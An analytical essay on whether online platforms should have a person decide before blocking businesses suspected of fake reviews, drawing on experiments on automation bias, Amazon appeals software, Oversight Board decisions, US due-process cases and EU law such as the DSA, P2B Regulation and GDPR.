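An owner's explanation also creates a risk, because the reviewer may judge the owner rather than the explanation. In an experiment reported in *Power Echoes* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026), 50 people judged real disputes between customers and merchants on Dianping. They tended to favour the party that displayed more power, such as by citing rules or threatening consequences. A restaurant chain whose lawyer cites the platform's policy by paragraph may therefore do better on appeal than a sole trader with an equally good case. When the researchers added suggestions labelled as AI output, most of these biases shrank, but one grew and a new one appeared. The suggestions came from human moderators' judgements, so the experiment measured the effect of the advice and its label, not the quality of any AI.

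*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks. None of the experiments described here tested employees who decide whether to block a business. They give good reason to doubt that adding a person automatically helps, but we can't infer from them how much a particular platform's reviewers achieve.

### Why people defer, and who takes the blame

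Green reviews earlier research showing that people defer to automated advice and reduce their own scrutiny, even after training and explicit instructions to verify it. London police officers who used live facial recognition, for example, judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. When people do overrule an algorithm, they often do so in the wrong cases.

Part of the explanation may be that people count the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who gets advice from an AI that has used some of the same information. Suppose the restaurant's score implies a 64.5% probability of guilt, largely because of the burst of forty reviews. The employee then notices the burst and considers it five times as likely if the owner is guilty as if the owner is innocent. Treating this as new evidence raises the odds of guilt from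 1.8:1 to about 9:1, or 90%. But the score already included the burst, so the probability should have stayed at 64.5%.

In the model, the AI's advice still helps a person who makes this mistake if the two have little information in common. If they share more information and the AI is weak, the person does better without the advice. So it can help to hide the score until the employee has looked at the evidence and written down a provisional view. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this, along with requiring employees to give reasons for agreeing with the AI as well as for disagreeing, limiting their workloads and auditing a sample of the cases where they agree. Green accepts that an early independent judgement can help, but doubts that training and design can fully solve the problem.

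His larger objection is that a human reviewer can make a bad system look acceptable. If officials don't trust an algorithm without frequent corrections, he argues, they should improve it or stop using it. Instead they point to the human check, and when something goes wrong they blame the person who performed it. After Detroit police arrested an innocent man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the technology blamed a sloppy investigation.

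Green writes about governments, but a platform could do the same. The platform in the earlier example could announce that a person approves every block, even though its employees confirm whatever the software flags and a third of the blocked businesses are innocent. A stricter threshold would help those businesses more, but it would also miss more guilty ones. The objection is much weaker against reviewers who pass the test with planted cases, because they reduce the harm and the platform can publish their results.

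### Facts that the software doesn't have

A human reviewer is most useful when they find new information rather than re-examine the score. The restaurant's owner might say that a television programme featured the restaurant on Friday evening, and the reviewer can confirm this in the broadcaster's schedule. If such a feature is twenty times as likely to accompany an innocent burst of reviews as a guilty one, the probability of guilt falls from 64.5% to about 8%.

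Other records, such as bookings and card payments, can show that the restaurant was unusually full that weekend, and sometimes that a particular reviewer ate there. This is evidence that the reviews are genuine, but the owner of a full restaurant can still buy fake ones. An invoice from a review broker would be strong evidence that the owner arranged the reviews, if the human reviewer could establish who paid it. Not finding an invoice shows little, since a guilty owner won't send one.

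None of this strictly requires a person. Software can ask an owner for a booking record and compare the names, and a person who never contacts the owner learns no more than the software did. A human reviewer's advantage comes from having extra facts, so it shrinks if the platform gives its software access to them too. But a person still has to judge unfamiliar explanations and suspicious documents. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, combinations of people and AI did better when they divided the work, for example by handling different sub-tasks. That finding is exploratory and may reflect other features of those experiments, but it fits having software find the burst of reviews and a person investigate its cause.

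### Software that predicts the second reviewer

The best recent evidence on what reviewers add comes from appeals by marketplace sellers. In *Reviewing the Reviewer*, Du, Li and Huang (2026), two of whom work for Amazon, describe software for a large online marketplace. One employee screens each appeal, and a second-tier reviewer rechecks those the first rejects. The software is designed to reach the same decision as the second reviewer.

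A language model first divides the record of each old appeal into the evidence, the checks employees performed on it, what each check implied, and the decision. When a new appeal arrives, the software finds up to five similar old ones and identifies the checks that settled them. It then searches the new file for the evidence needed to complete the same checks. If confirming a supplier's identity was essential in the old cases and the new file has no invoice, the software requests one instead of proceeding without it.

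In a preliminary test, a language model working from the case file alone agreed with the second reviewers in 70.8% of cases. Agreement rose to 87.5% when the model could request more information, and the full system reached 95.8%. The test had about 27 cases, so a single case changes each figure by about four points. A request for more information could also count as agreement, so some of the improvement may come from cases the model left undecided.

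From 17 January 2026 the software ran on live appeals. It agreed with the second reviewers in 132 of the first 136 cases, or 97.1% (the paper's abstract gives 96.3%, which would be 131). The published precision and recall figures imply this breakdown:

| Second reviewers' decision | Software reinstated | Software refused | Software asked for more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinstate (48) | 47 | 1 | 0 |
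| Refuse (87) | 0 | 84 | 3 |
| More information needed (1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A program that refused every seller would have agreed with the second reviewers in 87 cases, or 64%, so the software did far more than repeat the first refusal. It never reinstated a seller whom the second reviewers kept blocked, but it reinstated only 47, so the record is consistent with a true error rate as high as about 6% among reinstatements.

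Du and colleagues say the disagreements arose because people used tools that the software lacked, such as an internal diagnostic system and physical checks of warehouse bins. That explanation fits the three cases in which the software requested more information. It fits the fourth less well, because the software rejected that seller without indicating that anything was missing, and people reinstated the seller. If the software's decision had been final, the seller would have stayed blocked.

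An employee had already refused each of the 136 appeals, and second reviewers reversed 48 of those refusals, or 35%. Review by a person with the power to decide was therefore not enough to protect those 48 sellers. In a sample of 27 cases, appeals that ended in reinstatement involved an average of 4.9 checks, compared with 2.0 for the others. More thorough checking may have uncovered the mistakes, though reviewers may also write down more steps when they overrule a colleague.

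In one of the paper's examples, a seller won a reversal after three appeal stages and 107 days. A customer had received food three months past its expiry date, from stock that Amazon stored and shipped. The complaint was true, but the dispute was over whether the seller was to blame, much as a restaurant may have fake reviews that it didn't arrange. The seller sent purchase orders and stock records, and later an independent warehouse inspection. Reviewers contacted the supplier and found one defect in 4,523 transactions.

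### Agreement is not accuracy

The 97.1% measures how often the software matched the second reviewers, and nobody independently established which sellers deserved reinstatement. Suppose the second reviewers are right in 80 of 100 appeals and the software disagrees with them in three. The software could be right in as few as 77 appeals, if the reviewers were right in all three disagreements, or as many as 83, if they were wrong in all three. Its accuracy is within three points of theirs, so 97% agreement shows that the software is accurate only if the reviewers are.

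The software is also trained on their past decisions, so it can repeat their mistakes. If second reviewers routinely dismissed television features as an excuse, the software would probably reject those appeals too, and rejecting an innocent restaurant's appeal would count as a success. Du and colleagues don't say whether any of the 136 appeals concerned fake reviews.

### A refusal after one minute

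People who lose an appeal quickly often conclude that no human read it. FOX 9's *Facebook bans Minnesota radio exec after AI flags news posts* reports the case of Joel Glaser, who heads an association of public radio stations. On 25 June, Facebook told him it had suspended his account under its policy on child sexual exploitation. He appealed soon afterwards. Two hours later, Facebook emailed him to say it would review his information. One minute after that, it emailed again to say it had rejected his appeal and permanently disabled his account. He also lost access to a Minnesota history page with thousands of posts, where he was the lead administrator.

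Glaser's guess is that the software confused two posts he had shared, a missing-child alert and a story about a 104-year-old Holocaust survivor. Meta had not yet answered FOX 9's questions.

The one-minute gap doesn't prove that software refused the appeal. An employee could have looked at the case during the preceding two hours, and both emails could have gone out at the end. A person can also read two posts and press a button in under a minute. A three-week wait wouldn't have shown that a person decided either, since an appeal can sit in a queue that long before software rejects it in a second. Only the platform's records could settle the question, by showing who opened the case, what they looked at, and whether they could reverse the decision.

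If the review began when the first email said it would, nobody had time to ask Glaser a question and wait for his answer. He says the appeal consisted of scanning his face from several angles, with no space to explain anything. Whoever or whatever decided the appeal therefore didn't have his explanation, though a person might still have noticed from the posts alone that they were news. A restaurant owner with an appeal form like that would be much worse off, because a reviewer couldn't tell from the forty reviews alone who arranged them.

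## The arguments for and against requiring a human decision first

Even a good reviewer takes time and costs money, so a platform needs a reason to make a block wait for one. The argument for letting software block businesses alone has four premises:

1. There are too many suspected fakes for people to check.
2. Fraud pays for as long as the platform waits.
3. People are no more accurate or consistent than software.
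4. Appeals repair the errors that software makes.

If all four hold, a human decision beforehand is expensive and achieves little.

### Too many cases for people

The table shows how many employees would be needed for three kinds of checking, if each employee works 1,700 hours a year.

| What people check | Cases | Time for each | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that Google blocked or removed in 2025 | 292 million | 1 minute | 2,860 |
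| Fake profiles that Google removed in 2025 | 13 million | 30 minutes | 3,820 |
| Businesses flagged in the earlier example | 13,950 | 30 minutes | 4 |

Google handles too many individual reviews for people to check each one. It would need about 2,860 people to spend one minute on each review it acted against, and a minute is too short to look into a reviewer's history. It would need about 12,700 people if they also had to read the billion reviews it published.

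The argument that human review requires too many staff is much weaker for blocks on established businesses. In practice, a team deciding these blocks would need more than four people, because flags arrive in bursts, owners write in dozens of languages, and some cases take a day. But even a team of fifty would be less than 2% of the staff needed to check the reviews themselves.

A human-review requirement is harder to apply to profiles of businesses that never existed, since there are millions of them and removing one also counts as a block. Social networks have the same problem on a larger scale. McConnell, a member of the Oversight Board that Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, writes in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that Meta disables billions of accounts a year. At one minute per account, checking a billion accounts would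 take about 9,800 people working full-time for a year. Many of those accounts probably belonged to spammers and had no customers to lose, so requiring human review of them all would protect few people. A rule for established businesses therefore needs a test of which ones qualify, such as several years of ordinary reviews or a verified address. Fraudsters will try to pass the test, perhaps by buying an old profile, but that costs them money.

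### Fraud that pays during the delay

Businesses that buy fake reviews profit from them quickly. If the boost lasts three weeks and the reviews stay up for the two days a person takes to decide, the business keeps about a tenth of the gain.

The platform can hide the forty suspect reviews immediately, which ends the deception, and then have a person decide whether to block the restaurant. Once the reviews are hidden, a block mainly serves to deter the owner and others from trying again, and it deters almost as well if it starts two days later. The delay also matters less on a site that already takes months to remove fake reviews, as Amazon did.

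Waiting for a human decision can still do harm. An owner may buy new reviews every night to replace the ones that the platform hides. The platform may know that many of a restaurant's 900 reviews are fake but not which ones. And a scammer posing as a locksmith may collect deposits until the platform removes his profile. There is a good case for letting software act first in these cases. But the urgency only justifies stopping the harm until a person has reviewed the case, which may take a few days. It doesn't justify a thirty-day penalty.

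### Accuracy and consistency

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, defends the third premise in detail. Huq, a law professor, writes about government decisions, such as who gets bail or welfare. He considers four possible justifications for a right to a human decision and finds that none supports a general right. He argues that software often makes fewer mistakes of both kinds on tasks that people and software can both do. A human check can then make decisions worse, because people who correct some of the software's errors also add their own.

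Huq's main example is criminal sentencing. American federal judges once had to follow guidelines that worked like a simple algorithm. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory, and differences between judges grew sharply, almost doubling in some jurisdictions. One study he cites found that a defendant could get six more months just for being assigned a harsh judge. He also cites research in which probation officers overrode a risk assessment tool and made its predictions less accurate. In 2018, Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using an effective program for finding defective water pipes. The people who took over found far fewer.

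Huq concludes that we should judge a system by the overall mix of errors it produces, not by one person's case. Evelyn Douek argues similarly in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022) that regulators should look at how platforms design and run their moderation instead of concentrating on correcting individual decisions. If television features caused 1,000 of the 4,950 wrongful blocks in the earlier example, an engineer could prevent all 1,000 each year by making the software check broadcast schedules. Human reviewers would have to keep clearing the same kind of restaurant.

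Somebody has to discover the fault first, though, and some faults attract much more attention than others. Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) gives the example of the American no-fly list. Officials might well study and fix the software if it let a terrorist board a plane, but probably not if it mistook a four-year-old for a terrorist. Similarly, shoppers and regulators complain about the fake reviews that a platform misses, but when a café is wrongly blocked, its owner may be the only one to complain. Individual challenges are therefore one way to find a system's faults. Kaminski and Urban's *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) argues for an individual right to contest AI decisions in addition to regulation of whole systems. Citron and Pasquale's *The Scored Society* (2014) had asked for both in automated scoring, with regulators testing the systems and individuals getting a meaningful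 chance to challenge their scores.

Huq's claim about accuracy also has limits and may not cover attribution. He limits it to high-volume decisions with enough past data to train on, and he says that current tools generally find correlations rather than causes. Whether the restaurant arranged its forty reviews is a question about causes, and platforms seldom learn the true answer in past cases. The claim is therefore more convincing for detecting fake reviews than for deciding who arranged them. But Huq expected that this limit might disappear within a decade, and six years have passed.

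He also objects that having a human check only one of two possible outcomes distributes errors unevenly. That may be desirable for blocks, because a wrongful block can do more harm than a rightful one prevents.

Software is more consistent than people because it gives identical files the same result, but it also repeats its mistakes, while a second human reviewer might not repeat the first one's. Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that flaws in human judgement don't show that machines would decide better, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Those considerations matter little in establishing whether an owner paid a broker for fake reviews, but they matter more in choosing a penalty for an owner whose waiter recruited his cousins to write them.

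### What an appeal can't restore

A successful appeal restores the restaurant's page but not the business it lost during the block. So the fourth premise is true only of blocks that do little damage before the platform decides the appeal. The premise also assumes that the platform really reconsiders the block on appeal. Citron warns that hearing officers tend to presume the computer is right, and that people can't answer a decision if the notice doesn't explain it.

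The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (June 2026), its first decision on a permanent account ban, addresses both problems. Meta had disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers after two posts showed a female journalist's face with a bullseye over it. The Board upheld the ban because of these threats but criticised Meta's process. Meta didn't review the threats until the journalist complained to employees she knew. Its public pages contradicted each other about how many violations lead to a 30-day restriction. And because Instagram doesn't suspend accounts temporarily for policy violations, the penalties went directly from losing the ability to broadcast live to losing the account.

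The Board received more than 750 usable public comments, many from people who said that Meta had banned them automatically or refused their appeals within moments. It calls these experiences anecdotal, but says that an appeal isn't effective if it puts the decision through the same automated process again. It also says that people should be able to give written reasons and that platforms should prioritise human review in edge cases. The Board considers this especially important where a single violation leads to a ban. Because the case was a pilot, these are guiding principles for the industry, not formal recommendations to Meta.

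The decision supports human review on appeal, but it doesn't require a person to decide before every ban. The case doesn't test automated blocking either, because Meta's employees imposed this ban themselves. It was also easier to judge than a case of suspected fake reviews, since a bullseye on a face is visible in the post, while who arranged forty reviews has to be found out. And the delay left the journalist exposed to the threats, so waiting can also harm people.

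A platform can prioritise edge cases for human review only if it can recognise them. If it sends people only the cases its software scores as uncertain, they won't see a restaurant with a fraud score of 97, even if a television feature explains its sudden surge of reviews. The severity of the penalty is a better guide to which cases need review, because the platform knows it without relying on the software.

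SMEX (2026), a digital-rights group that had submitted comments to the Board, welcomed the decision. It wants Meta to stop reviewers from hearing appeals against their own decisions.

### When a block takes away a living

The argument for a human decision has three premises:

1. A block can end a livelihood.
2. Whoever holds that power owes the owner a hearing before using it.
3. Only a person can give a hearing.

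McConnell supports the first premise, writing that losing an account can take away a small business owner's livelihood. But in the earlier example, a month without a page costs the chain restaurant 0.5% of its income and the photographer 56%, so the premise is true of only some blocks.

The US Supreme Court drew a similar distinction between two kinds of government benefit. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), it held that welfare recipients must get a hearing before the government stops their payments, because they may have nothing else to live on while they wait. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it refused to extend this requirement to disability benefits, which don't depend on financial need. Justice Powell wrote for the majority that a disabled worker would probably need the money less than a welfare recipient and could seek other help.

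Eldridge's circumstances were much worse than that suggests. According to the dissent, after his benefits stopped, the lender foreclosed on his home, creditors repossessed the furniture, and he, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed. Powell answered that procedures should fit the general run of cases, not rare exceptions. A platform has to generalise too, but it can set separate rules for different kinds of block. Permanently removing a sole trader's page will usually threaten their livelihood, while a month-long freeze on new reviews seldom will.

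### A private company's freedom to choose

These court cases bind governments, not platforms. Powell describes due process as a constraint on "governmental decisions", and a platform is a private company with the right to choose its partners. A restaurant can drop its fishmonger without holding a hearing, so it is not clear why Google should have to hold one before it drops a restaurant.

This objection answers the constitutional argument, but a company may owe people fair treatment that no constitution requires. The comparison with the fishmonger works best when the platform's reason is a matter of taste. If the editors of a restaurant guide leave out a place because they dislike the food, there are no facts for a hearing to establish. But a platform that blocks a restaurant for buying reviews has made a factual accusation that may be false. If it also puts a warning on the page, it repeats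 the accusation to the restaurant's customers. Anyone who publicly accuses somebody of fraud ought to check the facts first, whether or not they work for a government.

A fishmonger dropped by one restaurant can sell to others, but a restaurant whose customers all use the same online map can't move to another one. The freedom to end the relationship is therefore worth much more to the platform than to the restaurant's owner, so the duty to give a hearing should be stronger for a dominant platform than for a small site with many competitors. A small site that had to give every suspected business a hearing might stop looking for fake reviews.

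Platforms can reply that owners agreed to their terms, though a review site may list a restaurant whose owner never signed up. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) opposes using contracts to move people into automated adjudication. It argues that vulnerable people shouldn't be induced to give up basic rights, even if some calculation shows they would be better off. This argument applies much better to a sole trader who has no alternative to the platform than to a chain with lawyers.

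### Weighing a hearing beforehand

Suppose a platform does owe the owner a hearing. The second premise also says that it must come before the block, which is the question Eldridge raised about his benefits. To decide how much procedure the government owed him, the Court weighed three factors:

- the private interest at stake
- the risk of a mistaken decision under the existing procedure, and how much another safeguard would reduce it
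- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard

A claimant who eventually won would receive all the missed payments, which counted in the government's favour under the first factor. But a restaurant that wins its appeal does not get back the money its lost customers would have spent.

The parties in Eldridge's case disagreed about the second factor because they calculated the reversal rate differently. Their figures ranged from 3.3% overall to 58.6% of appealed reconsideration decisions. Powell gave the figures limited weight, partly because claimants could submit new evidence at any stage. Platforms' reversal rates are hard to interpret for the same reasons.

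We can apply the test to the 13,950 flagged businesses, using the invented costs of a thirty-day block. Wrongly blocking a business does 9,000 of harm, and correctly blocking one prevents 3,000 of harm, or 100 a day. Suppose human review costs 20 per case and takes two days, during which the fake reviews stay up. Suppose also that one review team clears 60% of the innocent businesses and 10% of the guilty ones, while another clears 5% of all cases at random.

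| In millions | Careful team | Random team |
|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided by clearing innocent businesses | 26.73 | 2.22 |
| Harm allowed by clearing guilty businesses | −2.70 | −1.35 |
| Harm during the two-day delay | −1.62 | −1.71 |
| Staff | −0.28 | −0.28 |
| Net effect of the review | +22.13 | −1.12 |

Without review, blocking all 13,950 businesses would cause a net harm of about 17.6 million. Review by the careful team would instead produce a net benefit of about 4.6 million, while review by the random team would slightly increase the harm. Staff pay hardly affects either result. On these figures, the case for prior human review depends mostly on whether reviewers can tell innocent businesses from guilty ones.

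Citron thinks that the Court's test undervalues some safeguards in automated systems. Having an expert work out why a program made a mistake is expensive for one person's case, but once programmers fix the fault, every later case benefits at almost no extra cost. Suppose it costs 50,000 to find out that the software mistakes television features for fraud. That is far too much to spend on saving one restaurant from 9,000 of harm, but preventing 100 such blocks would avoid 900,000 of harm. A later article, *The Automated Administrative State*, accepts that agencies need modern technology but says they should adopt tools only when these strengthen the basis of the agencies' legitimacy.

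### The trainer and the drugged horse

A hearing soon after the block might be a reasonable compromise. The U.S. Supreme Court considered this in *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), a case with a problem much like attribution. On 24 June 1976, an official told John Barchi, a harness-racing trainer, that a urine test had found a drug in his horse after a race in New York two days earlier. Barchi said he was innocent, and two lie-detector tests supported his claim that he hadn't known about the drug. But New York's rules presumed that a trainer had either drugged the horse or failed to guard it properly, unless he could show otherwise. A steward suspended Barchi for 15 days, starting on 10 July.

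Five of the nine justices held that the state could suspend Barchi before a full hearing because it had probable cause to suspect him and an important interest in honest racing. But all nine agreed that the procedure was unconstitutional as the state had applied it. The law set no deadline for a hearing after the suspension and gave the racing board up to 30 days after the hearing to decide, so Barchi might well have served his entire penalty before anyone ruled on whether he deserved it.

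For a platform, the equivalent would be to impose a 30-day restriction and take five weeks to decide the appeal. Under the Court's reasoning, the platform could act on strong preliminary evidence but would have to decide the case properly while most of the restriction was still ahead. How quickly it must decide depends on the business. Four of the justices pointed out that horse owners immediately look for another trainer when theirs is suspended, and often don't come back. They wrote that when even a short suspension does lasting damage, the hearing must come before the suspension or immediately after it begins.

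The comparison supports automatic blocking less than it seems to. The Court accepted the presumption against Barchi because the rules made him responsible for guarding his horses, but a restaurant can't stop a rival from posting fake reviews on its page. Fake reviews are therefore weaker evidence against an owner than a drugged horse is against its trainer, and a platform that made the same presumption would blame many more innocent people.

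Barchi also had 16 days between hearing of the test result and being suspended, and he gave investigators his side more than once. A person then decided to suspend him, so he got human review beforehand, though not a formal hearing. The four justices added that the 16-day wait was hard to reconcile with the state's claim that it needed to act at once. A platform that emails owners two weeks before a restriction starts would also struggle to explain why nobody had time to look at the case.

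Eldridge also had human review before his payments stopped. A team that included a physician examined his file and told him its provisional conclusion, and he replied in writing. Neither case therefore supports blocking a business without prior human review. But software couldn't have replaced those reviewers in the 1970s, so the cases don't show that only a person can do the review.

### Whether software can hear a case

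Powell treats notice of the case and a chance to answer it as the essence of due process. Software can provide some of this by telling the restaurant's owner which weekend looks suspicious and checking the explanation. The appeals software for marketplace sellers reinstated nearly every seller that human reviewers reinstated, so a program can change the outcome when the evidence favours the seller.

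Requiring a human decision doesn't guarantee that a business owner will be heard. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to have AI draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and other evidence, cutting the work from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would sign or revise each draft, and the state would investigate every disagreement. The referee would have the final say, but five minutes is too short to read a long transcript, and the prospect of an investigation may discourage disagreement. Software that asks a business owner a relevant question and responds to the answer might give the owner more of a hearing.

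A person can consider something that the system's designers didn't foresee. Huq retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who couldn't get housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into the result. Huq accepts that the case is troubling but doesn't think it justifies a human decision for everybody, since people will introduce errors in other cases. He would prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* discusses his argument and suggests that public preferences for human decisions may weaken over time.

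Huq also questions whether a human decision shows more respect. Some people may find it humiliating to have a powerful stranger examine their failings and may prefer an impersonal program. But an owner accused of fraud could reasonably want a person to listen, even if the program were equally accurate. That preference deserves some weight, though it hardly justifies leaving other businesses exposed to a cheat for weeks.

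*The right to human decision*, a 2026 conference paper, distinguishes three versions of the right: to contest an AI decision with a human reviewer, to opt out of AI decisions in advance, or to exclude machines from certain decisions entirely. An appeal after the block could satisfy the right to contest. Opting out would require a person to decide before any block, but dishonest owners would also opt out if it gave them a few more weeks of sales. Excluding machines entirely makes little sense for review fraud, because software has to find the suspicious pattern first.

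Powell's opinion suggests that a person may still be needed when a decision depends on whether someone is believable. Disability cases mostly depended on medical reports, which the agency could assess from the file, while welfare cases often depended on whether the claimant was telling the truth. The television feature is like the medical reports, because a schedule can confirm it. But an owner who says she knew nothing about her waiter's cousins may have no document to prove it, so the platform has to decide whether to believe her. The tests of the appeals software don't show whether a program could do that.

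## What the law requires

Suppose a large platform suspends a wedding photographer's profile in Cologne for fake reviews. She is a sole trader with the same income as the photographer in the earlier example, so a month without the page costs her about 2,240. She says she didn't buy the reviews. European law gives her several ways to fight the suspension, but most are available only after the platform has acted.

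### Reasons and a complaint

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on how online platforms treat content and users. Article 17 requires a platform that suspends a business to give it a statement of reasons by the time the suspension starts. The statement must cover the facts the platform relied on, the rule the business allegedly broke, how long the suspension will last, how the business can contest it, and any use of automation in the decision. Article 17 does not require a human to make the decision, so the platform can comply by disclosing that software did everything.

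The duty to give reasons has an exception for deceptive commercial content posted in large volumes, and the DSA's preamble mentions bots and fake accounts as typical cases. This makes sense for the fake reviewers, since an explanation would help them avoid detection next time. If the platform applied the exception to the photographer too, it would be refusing her reasons because it had decided that she was behind the fakes, which she disputes. The exception is better read as covering the removal of the reviews and not the suspension of the business they praised.

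Next she can complain to the platform. Article 20, reproduced in Prighter's *Internal complaint-handling system*, gives her at least six months to do so, electronically and free of charge. The article covers suspensions imposed because "information provided by the recipients" of the service is illegal or breaks the platform's terms. Since other people wrote the reviews, a platform might argue that it suspended her for her behaviour instead. That argument looks weak, because the article also requires platforms to reverse a decision if the complaint shows that her "conduct does not warrant the measure taken". A link to a television programme that featured her work could show this.

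The platform must handle the complaint in a "timely" manner, but Article 20 sets no number of days.

### Does a person have to read the complaint?

Under Article 20(6), platforms must decide complaints under the supervision of suitably qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". This could mean that a person must take part in deciding each complaint, or that software may decide a complaint alone as long as qualified people supervise the system.

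Griffin and Stallman defend the second reading in Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024). They point out that staff can supervise decisions without examining every one. The DSA's preamble also says that complaint-handling *systems* are subject to human review where platforms use automation, but doesn't say the same of individual complaints.

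The article's wording fits the first reading better. It applies "not solely" to the decisions on complaints, in addition to requiring supervision. If supervising the system were enough, those words would add nothing. Griffin and Stallman also note that every moderation system is a hybrid of people and machines, because people design the software and supply the examples it learns from. If that involvement counted, no platform could break the rule.

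Their practical argument is stronger. They expect that a duty to review every decision would produce an overworked, badly paid workforce that approves whatever the software decided. They would prefer a smaller, better-trained staff who examine representative samples of decisions, understand what triggered the software and correct the causes of its mistakes. They also doubt that having a poorly paid stranger glance at a user's case respects her dignity.

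The staff time needed for human decisions depends on what people are complaining about. Platforms decided 45.3 million complaints in the EU in the second half of 2025. At five minutes each, these would be half a year's work for about 8,900 full-time employees, and at thirty minutes each, for about 53,300. But in the earlier example, only 1,440 of the 13,950 blocked businesses appealed. Thirty minutes per appeal would take 720 hours, less than half of one employee's working year.

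Griffin and Stallman want more for people in the photographer's position. They suggest that anyone who completely loses access to a platform should normally be able to appeal to a human representative and have a real exchange with moderators. They would allow narrow exceptions, such as spam and duplicate accounts. For fake reviews, that exception should apply only to the accounts that posted them, because extending it to the reviewed business would deny a human appeal to the owners most likely to need one.

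Even on the stricter reading of Article 20(6), the platform can block the photographer automatically and involve a person only if she complains.

### An outside body without the power to order anything

If the platform rejects her complaint, Article 21 lets her take the dispute to any certified independent body that covers this kind of case. The body should normally decide within 90 days of receiving the dispute, or 180 days if it is very complex. She pays nothing or a nominal fee. If she wins, the platform pays the body's fees and her reasonable expenses.

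The platform must cooperate in good faith, but it doesn't have to obey the decision. The duty to cooperate can achieve little in practice. Platforms failed to send Appeals Centre Europe the disputed content in most of the cases it decided. Suppose the platform takes three weeks to reject the photographer's complaint and the outside body takes the full 90 days. She has then been without her page for 111 days and lost about 8,300, and the platform may still refuse to reinstate her.

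She can also go to court at any stage. Article 54 gives her a right to seek compensation for losses caused by a breach of the DSA, but a wrongful block isn't automatically a breach. If the platform gave proper reasons and handled her complaint carefully but reached the wrong conclusion, she would probably have to rely on her contract and national law.

Small platforms have fewer duties. The rules on complaints and outside dispute settlement don't apply to micro or small enterprises, meaning those with fewer than 50 staff and a yearly turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. Very large platforms can't use this exemption. Small platforms must still give reasons, so a local booking site would have to tell the photographer why it had suspended her, but it could refuse to reconsider. The exemption saves small sites the cost of running an appeals department. Businesses also usually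 depend less on small sites, although a site that serves a single trade may supply most of a photographer's bookings.

### Warning before a termination

The Platform-to-Business Regulation (P2B Regulation), in force since 2020, protects companies and sole traders that use online services to reach consumers. A platform that terminates its whole service to a business must send its reasons at least 30 days in advance. The reasons must refer to the specific facts behind the decision, and the business must get a chance to clarify those facts through the platform's complaint process. Small platforms don't have to run such a process.

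This could help the photographer if the platform wants to remove her permanently. She would have a month to send it an explanation while couples could still find her page. The Regulation doesn't require a person to read the explanation, but a platform that receives it in time can avoid wrongly removing her.

The 30 days' notice is required only for termination, so a platform that restricts or suspends a service can wait until the restriction starts to give its reasons. A platform might therefore suspend the photographer immediately and announce at the same time that it will terminate her account in 30 days, which would make the notice of little use to her. If the suspension had no end date, she could argue that it was really a termination and that the platform owed her 30 days' notice before it began.

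Even for a termination, the platform need not wait if a legal duty requires it to act sooner, if national law gives it an imperative reason, or if it can demonstrate that the business repeatedly broke the platform's terms. The Regulation's preamble lists fraud among the situations in which an exception may arise, but that doesn't make every suspicion of fraud sufficient. A platform that relies on repeated violations must be able to prove them, and a single cluster of strange reviews is hardly enough proof.

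The Regulation also covers only services provided under a contract with the business. An owner who never signed up to a review site that lists her business may therefore have no rights under the Regulation.

German law may give the photographer stronger protection. In July 2021 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on two cases in which Facebook had deleted users' posts and temporarily blocked their accounts. It held that Facebook's terms were invalid because they didn't commit the company to a fair procedure. Notice afterwards could be enough for a deleted post, but before blocking an account Facebook had to tell the user what it intended and why, allow a reply and then decide again, with narrow exceptions. The court considered such a hearing workable even for a platform of Facebook's size, but didn't say that a person had to conduct it. The judgment predates the DSA and concerned hateful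 posts, so it may not fully apply to a business accused of buying reviews.

### The proposal to abolish the thirty days

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed repealing the P2B Regulation as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, the justification is that the DSA has made the Regulation's provisions partly redundant.

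That is true of the duties to give reasons and handle complaints. The DSA has no equivalent of the 30-day notice, so a repeal would remove the main EU rule that gives a business time to answer before a platform terminates its account. The repeal might take effect gradually. BILL's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, an automated legislative summary, reports that provisions that other laws refer to would remain in force until lawmakers amend those references, or until the end of 2032 at the latest, but it doesn't list those provisions.

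The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* describes the package as repealing "parts of" the P2B Regulation, without saying which parts. Negotiations couldn't begin because the European Parliament had no position yet. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments. The package was still before Parliament in November, so the 30-day rule remained in force.

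### The right not to be judged by software alone

Data protection law provides the strongest argument for human review before a block in the photographer's case. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Losing more than half her income for a month would very probably count. A short freeze on new reviews probably wouldn't, so the protection depends on how severe the block is.

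The GDPR protects information about people, not companies. The photographer's trading record is information about her because she and her business are legally the same person. If she set up a limited company to reduce her taxes, the platform would be suspending the company's profile, and she would find it much harder to rely on Article 22, even though her income and her dependence on the page would be the same. Excluding a restaurant chain from this protection is easier to defend, since a chain can usually survive a mistake, but the legal form of a business is only a rough guide to how much a block will hurt its owner.

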